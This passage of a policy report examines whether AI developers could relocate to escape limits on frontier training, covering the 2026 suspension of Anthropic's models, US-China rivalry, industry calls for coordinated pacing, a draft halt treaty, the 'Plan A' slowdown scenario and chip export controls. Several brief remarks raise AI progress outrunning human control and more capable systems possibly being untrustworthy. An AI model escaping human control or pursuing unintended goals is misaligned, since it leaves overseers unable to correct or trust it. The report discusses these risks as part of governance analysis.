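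Readers also disagreed about where a company could go. One argued that any country rich enough to host a frontier developer was either a major power or dependent on one, so the company would only exchange one government's control for another's. Others suggested Canada or Saudi Arabia. Woodruff expects the United States to resist a move to an ally too, noting that it has used sanctions and threats to make allies follow its policies on Iran and on chip exports to China.

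The argument is mostly convincing about a sudden departure. An American president would be very unlikely to let a company such as OpenAI ship its chips abroad, and the company would have little chance of staying at the frontier if the government objected.

### Slow growth abroad

A company could also shift abroad gradually, without moving any of its existing chips, and no single year's decision would look like an escape. Suppose a developer has a million chips, all in the United States. If it doubles its total each year and puts half of the new chips in other countries, after three years it will have 8 million chips, of which 3.5 million, or about 44%, are abroad.

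A reader of Woodruff's essay similarly argued that, over two years or more, where companies install new hardware matters more than where today's hardware is located. Another reader noted that Mistral, a French developer founded and heavily staffed by people from Meta and Google DeepMind, hires from American laboratories and buys American chips without objection from the US government. Woodruff agreed that staff could probably leave, but thought a mass departure would provoke a stronger reaction than a gradual one.

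Woodruff expects the government to resist gradual moves too, citing a Biden-era rule that required companies to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. But the Trump administration has abandoned that rule, and its own policy now makes some foreign expansion easier. The November exemption lets a cloud company headquartered in the United States send chips to its data centres in Malaysia without the new licence, as long as the exporter reports the shipment.

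That exemption also gives companies a reason to remain American. If a developer moved its headquarters from California to Singapore, shipments to its data centres there would no longer qualify. It could build a large foreign operation as an American company, but changing its legal home would put its supply of new chips at risk.

A developer that did not take that step would still be an American company, so its foreign data centres would not protect it from American rules that also applied abroad.

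### The suspension of Anthropic's models

In June 2026, the American government showed that it can act quickly against a frontier developer. On 12 June, Anthropic disabled its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after the Commerce Department barred it from giving any foreign national access to them. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own non-citizen employees (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic said it had no choice but to shut the models off for everyone.

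The government did not publish the order, so its exact legal basis was hard to judge, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that an American official had confirmed that the department sent the letter. The government's concerns involved the models' security capabilities, according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). The department withdrew the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert, 18 days after Anthropic announced it.

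The episode strongly supports Woodruff's view of what the executive branch can do. One letter cut off customers around the world from two leading models, without any new law. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called it an escalation in the use of export controls. The order also shut out some of Anthropic's own staff, which affected work inside the company. But the order restricted who could use two finished models, and a government that wanted to limit training would need a different measure.

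It also gave other countries a reason to try to attract Anthropic. Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, Alexander Pröll, wrote to the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, and proposed exploring how to establish Anthropic in the EU. He offered "legal certainty, market access, capital" and values that he thought suited the company, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext. According to The Decoder, he complained that the order had cut off the EU's market of 450 million people overnight.

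Pröll did not say how the move would work, and acknowledged that people would doubt it was possible. Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters. In Germany, a politician named Mieves made a similar proposal but told DW that it would probably fail and that he wanted Europe to "think much bigger". The European Commission instead asked Washington to restore access, The Next Web (2026) reported.

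These proposals are evidence that some European politicians would welcome a frontier developer, but only very weakly suggest that one would come. None addressed where Anthropic would get its chips or how it would take its models out of the United States against the government's wishes. The suspension may have made a move more attractive, but it also showed the company how Washington might respond to one.

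Anthropic accepted some government control. In a statement quoted by EIN Presswire, it said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair process set out in law. If other developers agree, an unpredictable government might give them more reason to leave than a strict one with clear rules.

Jurisdiction shopping for chips and investment is well documented, and so is withholding products from strict markets. It remains conjecture that an American or Chinese frontier developer would change countries to avoid a limit on its work. None has done so yet, but this is only modest evidence that none will, because neither country has imposed a cap on training that would give a developer a reason to leave. The first serious cap would be a much harder test, especially for companies that already had large data centres abroad.

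## How does rivalry between states change what firms and governments will accept?

Neither the United States nor China has capped frontier training, partly because each fears handicapping its own firms against its rival's. The same fear has made both governments more willing to control who may buy those firms, invest in them or use what they make. Beijing undid the sale of Manus, and Washington cut foreigners off from two of Anthropic's models.

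### "The Chinese won't pause"

On 8 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued against restraint: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress quoted the remark in its proposal for talks on pacing. Bessent also said that if China won the AI race, "nothing else would matter" (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*).

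The remark is a good argument against an American pause that China doesn't join. Chinese laboratories would carry on, and Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest might catch up in about six months. Most advocates of restraint, including Anthropic, already accept this argument.

Bessent's remark doesn't refute the case for a joint limit, because he did not address how each state would act if it expected restraint from the other. To refute it, he would have to show that China would refuse to pause even if the United States paused too and each could check on the other. China's unwillingness to stop alone is poor evidence of that, since the United States won't stop alone either, and a Chinese official could use the same sentence to defend China's refusal.

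Advocates have a harder time answering his claim that nothing else would matter. The more a state fears defeat, the surer it must be of its rival's compliance before slowing its own development.

There is little evidence about whether China would accept a mutual limit. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a slowdown. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman said they agreed with him, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Two days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun condemned "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and called for AI's "open and inclusive development".

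Guo's response sounds like a refusal, but it addressed a plan that would slow everyone while keeping China behind. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reported that Amodei asked for a slowdown but also warned that a Chinese lead would pose a "grave danger" and urged Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The ministry's December reply to a question about a global, verifiable pause was less hostile but committed China to nothing. There is no public sign that Washington has ever offered Beijing a mutual limit.

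It is also doubtful that Chinese agreement would be enough for Washington. On 13 September, Trump played down calls for a slowdown, saying that the United States was ahead and that "whoever wins AI, wins". If he believes that, he has a reason to keep going whatever China does. The Center for American Progress reads Bessent's remark as leaving open whether Chinese cooperation would change the American position.

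Bessent's later statements suggest that he thinks China will cooperate on some risks, but he has not said that he would accept a joint cap. Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he said on 16 September that the United States was "open to discussions on avoiding shared risks", and that the administration had flatly rejected the industry's calls to pace development. In October he criticised AI "alarmism" but conceded that more cooperation with China was desirable (*Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns*, International Business Times, 2026). The dialogue he described in November included no commitment to slow down, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

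In May, Bessent argued that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails only because America was ahead in AI (Lawder 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). If he is right, the lead gives Washington bargaining power, but that power can lead to limits on both countries only if Washington is willing at some point to bargain over its own development.

### The same argument against milder rules

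American politicians also invoke China against rules much weaker than a pause in AI development. *New York's AI data center pause sparks warnings US could lose ground* (Bennett, 2026) reports that when New York paused the construction of AI data centres in July 2026, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the decision "backwards" and Senator John Fetterman warned that "China wins". A pause in one state would probably do little to reduce the US lead in compute. The argument attracts opponents of regulation partly because they can use it against almost any rule that costs an AI firm money.

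The US federal government has put similar reasoning into policy. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an administration focused on winning the AI race, particularly against China, and on removing rules it considers burdensome. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended limiting federal AI funding for US states with onerous AI rules. An executive order that December set up a task force to challenge state AI laws.

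US states have continued to legislate, but the strictest proposals have failed. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely (a "kill switch"). None of the newer bills that CSIS examined in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York includes this requirement. CSIS links its absence to pressure from interested groups, including AI companies, so the absence is better evidence of what firms will accept than of fear of China.

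### Why third countries offer lighter rules

A country that hosts a data centre gets the investment but bears little of the risk from the models trained there. Suppose that hosting a frontier data centre is worth $1 billion a year to a small country, and that the work done there adds $20 billion a year in expected harm worldwide. If 1% of that harm falls on the host, it loses $0.2 billion. The host then has a net gain of $0.8 billion a year, while the world, including the host, has a net loss of $19 billion.

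If strict conditions drove the developer to a neighbouring country, the host would lose its $1 billion and still face the same $0.2 billion in expected harm. Each potential host therefore has a reason to offer slightly lighter rules than the others.

Rivalry between the great powers may strengthen the host countries' position. The United States has an international AI supply-chain initiative called Pax Silica, and China has answered it with the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. A country pressed by one power to adopt strict rules could turn to the other for chips, models or investment.

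The incentive is clearer than the evidence that governments have acted on it. CSIS finds that international AI meetings have shifted from safety towards sovereignty, investment and adoption. Britain held an AI Safety Summit in 2023, France an AI Action Summit in 2025 and India an AI Impact Summit in 2026. But a government can want investment without promising weak safety rules in return. Austria's offer to Anthropic included "legal certainty" as well as capital.

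American states competed for data centres in a similar way, offering tax breaks for years, but legislators are now introducing restrictions at a record pace, according to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026). Pennsylvania requires developers who want state permits to make binding commitments on matters such as energy costs and environmental protection. Hosts can therefore move from competing for data centres to restricting them, but here residents were objecting to electricity prices, water use and noise, which affect them directly. A host has much less reason to reject a data centre because of the models it trains.

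### Firms as security assets

Rivalry also leads governments to treat AI firms as part of national defence. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, notes June 2026 reports that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations. Yet earlier that year, according to the Miami Herald, the Pentagon had declared the same company a threat to the American supply chain, under an authority it normally reserves for foreign adversaries.

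The dispute began when Anthropic asked the government for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In September a federal appeals court upheld the designation. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. When a state depends on a firm's product, the firm's efforts to limit how that product is used can therefore count against the firm.

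Closer government control of AI laboratories could make it easier to enforce a cap on AI abilities under a future agreement. But it also gives the security services an interest in the abilities that the cap would limit. An agency that uses frontier models to break into Chinese networks, for example, is unlikely to want slower progress on them.

### The American release framework

The Trump administration departed most clearly from its opposition to AI rules after Anthropic restricted access to Mythos in April 2026. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said officials were studying an order that would let companies release models with major security implications only "after they've been proven safe". Trump's executive order of 2 June was weaker. According to CSIS, its framework is voluntary, and participating companies give the government access to their models before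 release.

The framework has been less voluntary in practice. OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after officials decided its abilities resembled those that had led to the restrictions on Anthropic, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). The Center for American Progress calls the arrangement a secret, de facto licensing system. As of September the government had not published the framework, despite demands from Congress and lawsuits seeking its release.

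The Center also reports that the framework exempts Chinese open-weight models. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, the administration reportedly considered acting against such models, but American technology companies objected. The secrecy makes the exemption hard to confirm, and the Center is a critic of the administration. If the report is right, an American developer may have to wait for officials before releasing a model, while a Chinese developer can let Americans download its own immediately.

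A practical reason for the difference is that the framework relies on developers handing over unreleased models, which Washington can't easily make a company in Beijing do. Washington could restrict the American businesses that host or use Chinese models, but that would again burden American firms.

The exemption has left American firms more constrained than foreign ones, so rivalry does not simply weaken rules at home. Shortly before the September talks, China's state broadcaster, CCTV, published a post arguing that if the United States wanted to discuss rules, it should first prove that they were equally effective against its own companies. The Center points out that Washington had already restricted American releases but not Chinese ones. American firms therefore have a fair grievance, which they could use to argue either for a common rule that also covers Chinese developers or for dropping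 the rule altogether.

### The dispute over copying models' outputs

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Firms can do this with models they own, but American officials and companies object to Chinese laboratories doing it with closed American models. It gives the laboratories some of the benefit of expensive research without access to the model file.

The accusations have grown more serious during 2026. In April, Guo called American claims about AI laboratories' intellectual property "utterly groundless" (Xinhua, *China urges US to stop technological coercion*, 2026). When Washington threatened sanctions over Kimi K3, the Chinese Ministry of Commerce responded on 27 July that distillation was widespread in both countries (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). In September, the US government issued a cybersecurity warning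 on the subject, and Bessent told Congress that America needed more open-source models of its own to compete (Revell, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*, 2026).

The dispute makes restraint harder because each government takes it as evidence of the other's intentions. Americans who believe that Chinese firms copy their models have reason to expect China to cheat on a cap. Chinese officials can see the threatened sanctions and the chip controls as an attempt to hold their country back. The dispute also takes up time at meetings, and the Center for American Progress urged both governments not to spend all of the September dialogue on distillation and export controls.

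Distillation also gives American firms a reason to keep their strongest models in-house, where nobody can copy their answers. But outsiders would then know less about what the firms had built, which could make a rival more suspicious.

The accusation is in tension with Bessent's case against a pause. If Chinese laboratories depend heavily on the outputs of American models, an American pause would eventually slow them too, because they would run out of better models to copy. They could still catch up with the last American release, but they would need their own research to get ahead. Someone who thinks distillation explains most of China's progress should therefore worry less about China racing ahead during a pause. If distillation explains only a little of that progress, an American pause would be riskier, but the complaint about copying would matter less.

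According to the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic has called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations" but denies ever advocating a ban on open-weight models. Like Amodei's essay, this position combines a shared concern about safety with measures to preserve an American lead. Chinese officials have reason to distrust that combination, even if Anthropic is sincere about both.

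### Anthropic's conditions for slowing down

Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism when it published *When AI builds itself* on 4 June, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The essay bases its case on how much AI research Claude already does. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase. In a test of speeding up a small model's training code, Claude's average speed-up rose from about 3× in May 2025 to about 52× in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4×.

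Claude was less reliable at deciding what to do next. Anthropic tested its models on 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course, and its best model suggested a better next step 64% of the time. When the researcher's choice had been strong, models did better only about 20% of the time. Anthropic ran these tests itself and used another Claude model as the judge, but the results support its claim that much of the work of AI research is being automated sooner than human judgment.

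Anthropic wants the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development. It wants verified restraint by its rivals and assurance that nobody could use a slowdown to jump ahead in secret. Without these conditions, it fears the least cautious developers would catch up and leave everyone less safe. The company promised to research the necessary verification systems and organise talks with policymakers and other developers.

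No such systems exist yet, so the promise doesn't oblige Anthropic to slow down now, but it is a public commitment that others could hold the company to later. After the hacking incidents disclosed in July, Anthropic went further and said the industry should adopt a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing as soon as possible".

Goldstein, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, agrees with the warning but criticises the essay for never mentioning China. He thinks Beijing is unlikely to join and is interested in safeguards largely as a way to reduce America's lead. Amodei addressed the omission in his September essay, saying that global pacing would require Chinese cooperation. But this did not resolve Goldstein's doubt, and Amodei's demand for continued chip restrictions may have made that cooperation less likely.

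### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. They argued that AI may soon automate AI research, that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control it, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

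The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies. OpenAI expected the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future" and offered to contribute to work led by the US government. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials.

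*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz, gives an early count of signatures from three companies, with staff numbers from LinkedIn.

| Employer | Signatures | Staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The total later passed 1,300. The signatories' seniority is more impressive than their share of the workforce, and very few people from Musk's xAI seem to have signed.

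The signatories also disagreed with one another in comments quoted in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted the laboratories to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people must coordinate to slow down in order to survive.

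### Objections to the companies' requests

Some critics suspect that the companies want rules that would protect their profits or their lead. The suspicion is reasonable, given that OpenAI helped write the statement and Anthropic wants to keep chips from its Chinese competitors. But a real slowdown would be expensive for the companies. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI. Still, asking for tools commits the companies to very little, so the statement is only weak evidence that they would accept a limit that hurt their business.

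A fairer criticism is that the statement is vague. It doesn't say what the tools would be, what would trigger their use or how much they would slow development. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about AI, welcomed the statement but thought that phrases such as "address emerging risks" understated the danger of human extinction. Mowshowitz replied that fewer people would have signed a blunter statement, and that people who disagree about when to slow down can still agree to prepare. The wording won broad support but left the hardest disagreements unresolved.

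Competition law is a more practical obstacle. Rival companies that agree to limit their output risk breaking antitrust law even if their motive is safety, a problem Geoff Penington of OpenAI mentioned when he signed. This is one reason to ask for a government-led scheme. A September appeal on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) instead urged the laboratories to negotiate a pacing framework immediately, with independent verification, because AI was moving faster than governments. The companies would then not have to wait for Washington to act, but they might still need it to give them legal protection.

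The statement may also have come too late, or be addressed to the wrong audience. One reader of Mowshowitz's post compared it to the efforts of physicists who opposed nuclear weapons and had little influence on policy. Congressman Josh Gottheimer supported the statement in August and called for mandatory rules (Gottheimer (2026), in *STATEMENT*), but the administration rejected pacing the following month. Mowshowitz answers that the tools will take time to build, so if work on them waits for a consensus on slowing down, there could be no way to act on that consensus. Bessent's objection doesn't apply to this work, because developing ways to verify a joint limit would not require American laboratories to pause.

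## What would an agreement forbid, and how would it reach firms in other countries?

The employees who asked for tools to pace AI did not say what limits those tools would enforce, but two American research groups have proposed detailed ones. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted a treaty that would stop anyone from developing stronger general-purpose AI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a scenario in July 2026 called "AI 2040: Plan A", in which the United States and China slow development but let it continue. Both plans begin with those two governments, so both need a way to reach a firm that moves to a country outside the agreement.

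### A treaty to halt development

The draft treaty limits the size of a training run and the number of chips that anyone can keep together without monitoring.

| Limit | Level | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Strict threshold | 10^24 FLOP | Nobody may train a new model with more |
| Post-training threshold | 10^23 FLOP | Nobody may use more to retrain a model that already exists |
| Monitored threshold | 10^22 FLOP | Developers need approval before using more |
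| Chip clusters | 16 H100-equivalents | Owners must keep larger clusters in declared, monitored sites |

The strict threshold is low. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and 50 to 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. The 100,000-chip cluster described earlier could reach the threshold in about seven hours. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody can predict how much training makes a model dangerous, and because better algorithms keep getting more out of the same compute. People could keep using existing models, many of which they have already downloaded, but could not retrain them heavily.

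A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to show its code and data to the treaty's technical body and use only methods on an approved list. It would also need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The technical body could make exceptions for purposes such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

The rule on clusters would affect few individuals, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half of full speed in a low-precision number format, these chips would take about a week to reach the monitored threshold and two years to reach the strict one. Governments would have 120 days to find every larger cluster. Large data centres could keep their locations and owners, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a shared building and use it remotely.

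The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms could make a small training run as dangerous as a large one. The restrictions cover work that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, training methods that spread a run across many unmonitored sites, and better AI chips. Parties could not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish work that the draft prohibits outright. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, could continue.

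The draft concentrates on training and leaves people free to run the models they have, because Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models were not obviously capable enough to do much to advance superintelligence. They add that if a model could automate much of AI development, governments would have to control its use too, which would be more invasive. Claude now does so much of Anthropic's research that the 2025 judgment is out of date, and a treaty signed today would probably need controls on use from the start.

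### A slowdown that ends in 2040

Plan A assumes that an unrestrained race would produce superintelligence in 2030. In the scenario, the two governments halt all compute-heavy AI research for about six months in 2029 while they negotiate. Companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek then resume training under a ceiling on capability, which both countries raise at the same time. In the mid-2030s they pause again once AI matches the best human experts, and use that AI to work on alignment, which means making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, though the pause could continue if alignment remained unsolved.

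Plan A mainly bans a rapid jump in capability driven by automated AI research. Firms can still build data centres and sell AI services, and customers' conversations stay private. The economy in the scenario still roughly doubles every year, according to 80,000 Hours' interview with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

Training and AI research would be allowed only in special data centres that publish almost everything they do, including code, training methods and experiments. The trained parameters and some of the data would stay secret, because anyone who stole a finished model could use it to start a secret programme. *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, one of the scenario's supplements, calls this "total research transparency". It would let outside experts check a company's safety claims and remove much of the reason to race for a better algorithm, since every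 competitor would see the algorithm immediately.

Openness would also help cheats. The supplement very roughly estimates that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak to secret projects, compared with 14% if researchers worked in sealed sites they could not leave. It accepts the higher leakage because it treats bad regulation as a greater concern than secret projects.

Kokotajlo's team puts the chance that governments adopt something like Plan A at 5–20%, and he sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if they do. In the scenario, the United States does little until it has a deal with China. Kokotajlo has since reconsidered that order, and he told Lawfare in August that a deal would be more likely if the United States had already regulated its own companies.

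### Why the two plans disagree

| | Draft treaty | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier training | Prohibited | Allowed under a rising ceiling |
| Research on better algorithms | Mostly prohibited | Slowed and published |
| Supply of AI chips | Continues, possibly with a cap | Grows quickly |
| Rule-making | A council that starts with the United States and China | Each country regulates its own firms, within jointly agreed limits |
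| Duration | Until development is safe, perhaps decades | Until about 2040 |

Plan A's supporters doubt that a ban would last long enough. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, notes that the START nuclear treaties lasted a few decades and the Iran nuclear deal barely two years. He also cites the team's estimate that a government hiding 1.5% of its chips would need somewhat more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. If these figures are a good guide, an agreement would delay the danger for only a limited time, and the signatories should use that time to build AI systems that can help with alignment.

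Scher and colleagues regard that as an irresponsible gamble, because the first systems able to help might not solve the problem quickly, and more capable ones might not be trustworthy. They prefer a long halt, which leaders could end early, to one that might prove too short.

The disagreement is narrower than the table suggests. *A Short Summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the scenario's test, under which a ban is the better choice if the deal is stable and stronger AI would do little for safety early on. One scenario author told a critic that a ban "might even be better than Plan A". Nobody has good evidence on either condition, and the record of arms control supports Alexander's worry only loosely. A ban would stop both powers from building something neither has, whereas START limited weapons both sides already had and the Iran deal restricted one country's nuclear programme.

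### Rules that follow people and firms

Suppose an American laboratory opens a subsidiary in a country that has not joined the agreement, sends 200 researchers there and rents 10,000 H100s. With the chips running at 40% of full speed, the subsidiary could complete a training run of about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, which is 30 times the draft treaty's strict threshold.

The draft requires each party to prevent forbidden training and research by "any entity within its jurisdiction". It also forbids parties to assist prohibited research elsewhere, and is meant to cover a company in one country whose employee in a second country operates chips in a third. In a post defending the draft, MIRI's governance team writes that these duties should still apply to people and organisations that move abroad, so that a researcher who moved to a country outside the agreement to do banned work would risk arrest.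 The post also suggests paying former AI developers to do safer research, which would make them more expensive for a rogue state to hire.

Governments would need new laws to make this work, because a treaty does not usually bind individuals directly. The Chemical Weapons Convention already requires its members to apply their criminal law to their own nationals anywhere in the world. In October 2022, the United States barred its citizens and permanent residents, even those living in China, from supporting advanced chip production there without a licence.

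A law of this kind does not cover foreigners who have gone home, and AI research depends heavily on foreigners. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) found that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. American and Chinese laws on nationals would therefore not cover many of the people whom a laboratory that moved to escape the rules would most want to hire, unless those people's countries joined the agreement.

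The global minimum corporate tax shows how a rule can reach a firm without every country's consent. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 that multinationals with annual revenue of at least €750 million should pay at least 15% wherever they operate. If a subsidiary earns $1 billion in a country that taxes it at 5%, it owes a further $100 million, ignoring deductions. The host country can collect that money. If it doesn't, the parent company's country can, and if that country doesn't, other countries where the group operates can. A firm therefore gains little by moving to a tax haven, and a haven that doesn't collect the extra tax loses that revenue to other countries.

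An AI agreement could copy the order of enforcement used for the global minimum tax. The host state would enforce the cap on training, the parent company's state would step in if the host didn't, and the states that supply the chips would step in if neither did. But unlike unpaid tax, which a government can collect years later, a training run can't be undone once the model exists. A powerful country can also win exemptions from a common rule. In January 2026, after pressure from the Trump administration, the countries participating in the tax agreed to exempt groups with American parents from the charges that other countries could impose. A similar exemption for American AI firms would defeat the purpose of a cap.

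Plan A relies less on where a firm or its staff are. It would put inspectors from several countries in the data centres that train new models, so a company that moved its training to Switzerland would face the same inspectors there. It would place some of those data centres in third countries so that the two powers could destroy them if the deal collapsed. A laboratory that fled to a country outside the agreement could use algorithms published anywhere in the world, but it would have trouble getting chips.

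### Control of chips

Both plans depend on this shortage. The draft treaty would generally approve sales of AI chips between parties and refuse sales to non-parties. It is stricter about chipmaking machines, because a chip lasts only a few years but a factory can keep supplying a country long after that country leaves the agreement. Even between parties, a sale of these machines would need approval from both the United States and China. Plan A would have the two governments instruct chipmakers to sell only to licensed customers, whose data centres both sides could inspect.

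The draft would also require permission to sell non-members any other chip made with a 28-nanometre process or a finer one. That process is old enough that the rule would cover the processors in ordinary phones and laptops. This would give the coalition enormous leverage over a small country and make the agreement look much more like an economic blockade than a rule about AI.

Non-parties could still rent chips inside member countries, where inspectors could check how they were used. Chips that non-parties already own are a harder problem. They wear out and become outdated, but the runaway laboratory in the example needed only 10,000 of them for three months. MIRI therefore considers it vital that every country with a very large stock of AI chips join.

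American law has already linked chip supplies to the buyer's country. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes how the Biden-era rule on AI chips, since abandoned, gave the closest allies almost unrestricted access to advanced chips and set strict limits for a middle group. The paper also warns that cloud companies naturally move towards places with cheap power, few hurdles and generous incentives. The rule was meant to control that movement, but it sorted countries mainly by how far Washington trusted them with the technology, and a country did not improve its position by limiting its own AI development.

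In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on new AI data centres in the United States until Congress passes safeguards for workers, consumers and the environment. Their bill would also bar exports of AI chips and other computing hardware to countries without similar laws, so that companies could not avoid the moratorium by building in a country such as Malaysia. It has not become law. Other chip bills in the same Congress have different aims. The Chip Security Act would help exporters confirm where chips are, and the GAIN AI Act would put American buyers ahead of customers in countries such as China.

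The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill has the right mechanism for reaching firms abroad, a condition on chip exports, but it would not limit training on chips that are already installed. On its own, it would also work only while foreign buyers could not get enough chips elsewhere. Huawei makes too few chips to replace Nvidia now, but an American embargo on most of the world would give China a strong reason to expand production. Under a joint agreement, China would apply the same condition to its own exports, so buyers could not avoid it by switching to Chinese chips.

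### Trade with countries that stay out

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the most encouraging precedent for restricting trade with non-parties. Its members stopped importing the main chemicals from non-members, and later stopped exporting to them. They also restricted imports of products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A factory owner who moved to a non-member to escape the rules would have lost most export markets. A non-member that followed the rules could apply for an exemption from the trade restrictions.

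Every member of the United Nations had joined the Montreal Protocol by 2009. It is hard to tell how much its trade rules contributed, because rich members also paid for poorer countries to stop using ozone-depleting chemicals and gave them ten extra years to do it. MIRI proposes a similar mixture for AI. Members would ban AI services from countries that had not joined, help poorer countries pay for monitoring, and let them use the coalition's computing clusters for approved purposes.

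The comparison with the Montreal Protocol fails for border inspections. An inspector can test a refrigerator for a banned chemical, but can't test a drug or software to find out whether an illegal model helped design it. The Protocol's members faced a similar problem when they considered banning products, such as some electronics, that manufacturers had made with the chemicals but that no longer contained any. They decided in 1993 that this was not feasible. Much of the value of a forbidden AI model would lie in products that were made with its help but don't contain it.

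Substitutes also made the Protocol easier to join. Chemical companies could sell replacements that cooled a refrigerator about as well, and some of them expected to profit from the change. A government that gives up frontier AI has no obvious replacement. The closest is access to existing models, which is why both plans let people keep using them.

### Certifying whole countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a different way to use market access. An international organisation would set minimum standards for civilian AI and check whether each country's laws and enforcement met them. It would certify whole jurisdictions, and national regulators would continue to deal with individual firms.

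Certified countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs to those countries. A country might have to adopt both restrictions to be certified, so each new member would make staying out more expensive for the rest.

In the earlier example, a small country gained $0.8 billion a year by hosting a frontier data centre under light rules. If certified countries refused $10 billion of its exports, and its economy lost a tenth of their value, it would lose $1 billion, which is more than it gained, and have a reason to tighten its rules. Certified countries would also shut out the products of any firm that moved there. The host's other exporters would have a reason to oppose the firm's presence, because they would lose sales too.

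Trager and colleagues borrow from aviation, shipping and anti-money-laundering work, where international bodies already assess how well governments enforce common standards. Their approach respects national authority more than the draft treaty does, because foreign inspectors would not have to approve individual training runs, but it gives less assurance. A government could pass good laws and quietly exempt one favoured laboratory. The scheme also leaves out military AI, so a state could move its most advanced work into a defence programme. Withholding a certificate from the United States or China would be even harder, because few countries could afford to stop trading with either.

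Shipping shows both the danger and a remedy. A shipowner can register a vessel in a country to which it has little real connection, a practice known as using a flag of convenience. That country is mainly responsible for enforcing safety rules, but it earns fees from shipowners, which gives it a reason to be lenient. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than 40% of the world's shipping by tonnage.

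Port states responded by inspecting foreign ships themselves. Several maritime conventions require them to treat ships from non-members no more favourably than ships from members, so a ship cannot avoid inspection by changing flags. European countries and Canada also publish a ranking of flags by how often inspectors detain their ships, and inspect ships with low-ranked flags more often. Liberia and the Marshall Islands now rank well, which suggests that a registry can attract foreign owners without having the lowest standards.

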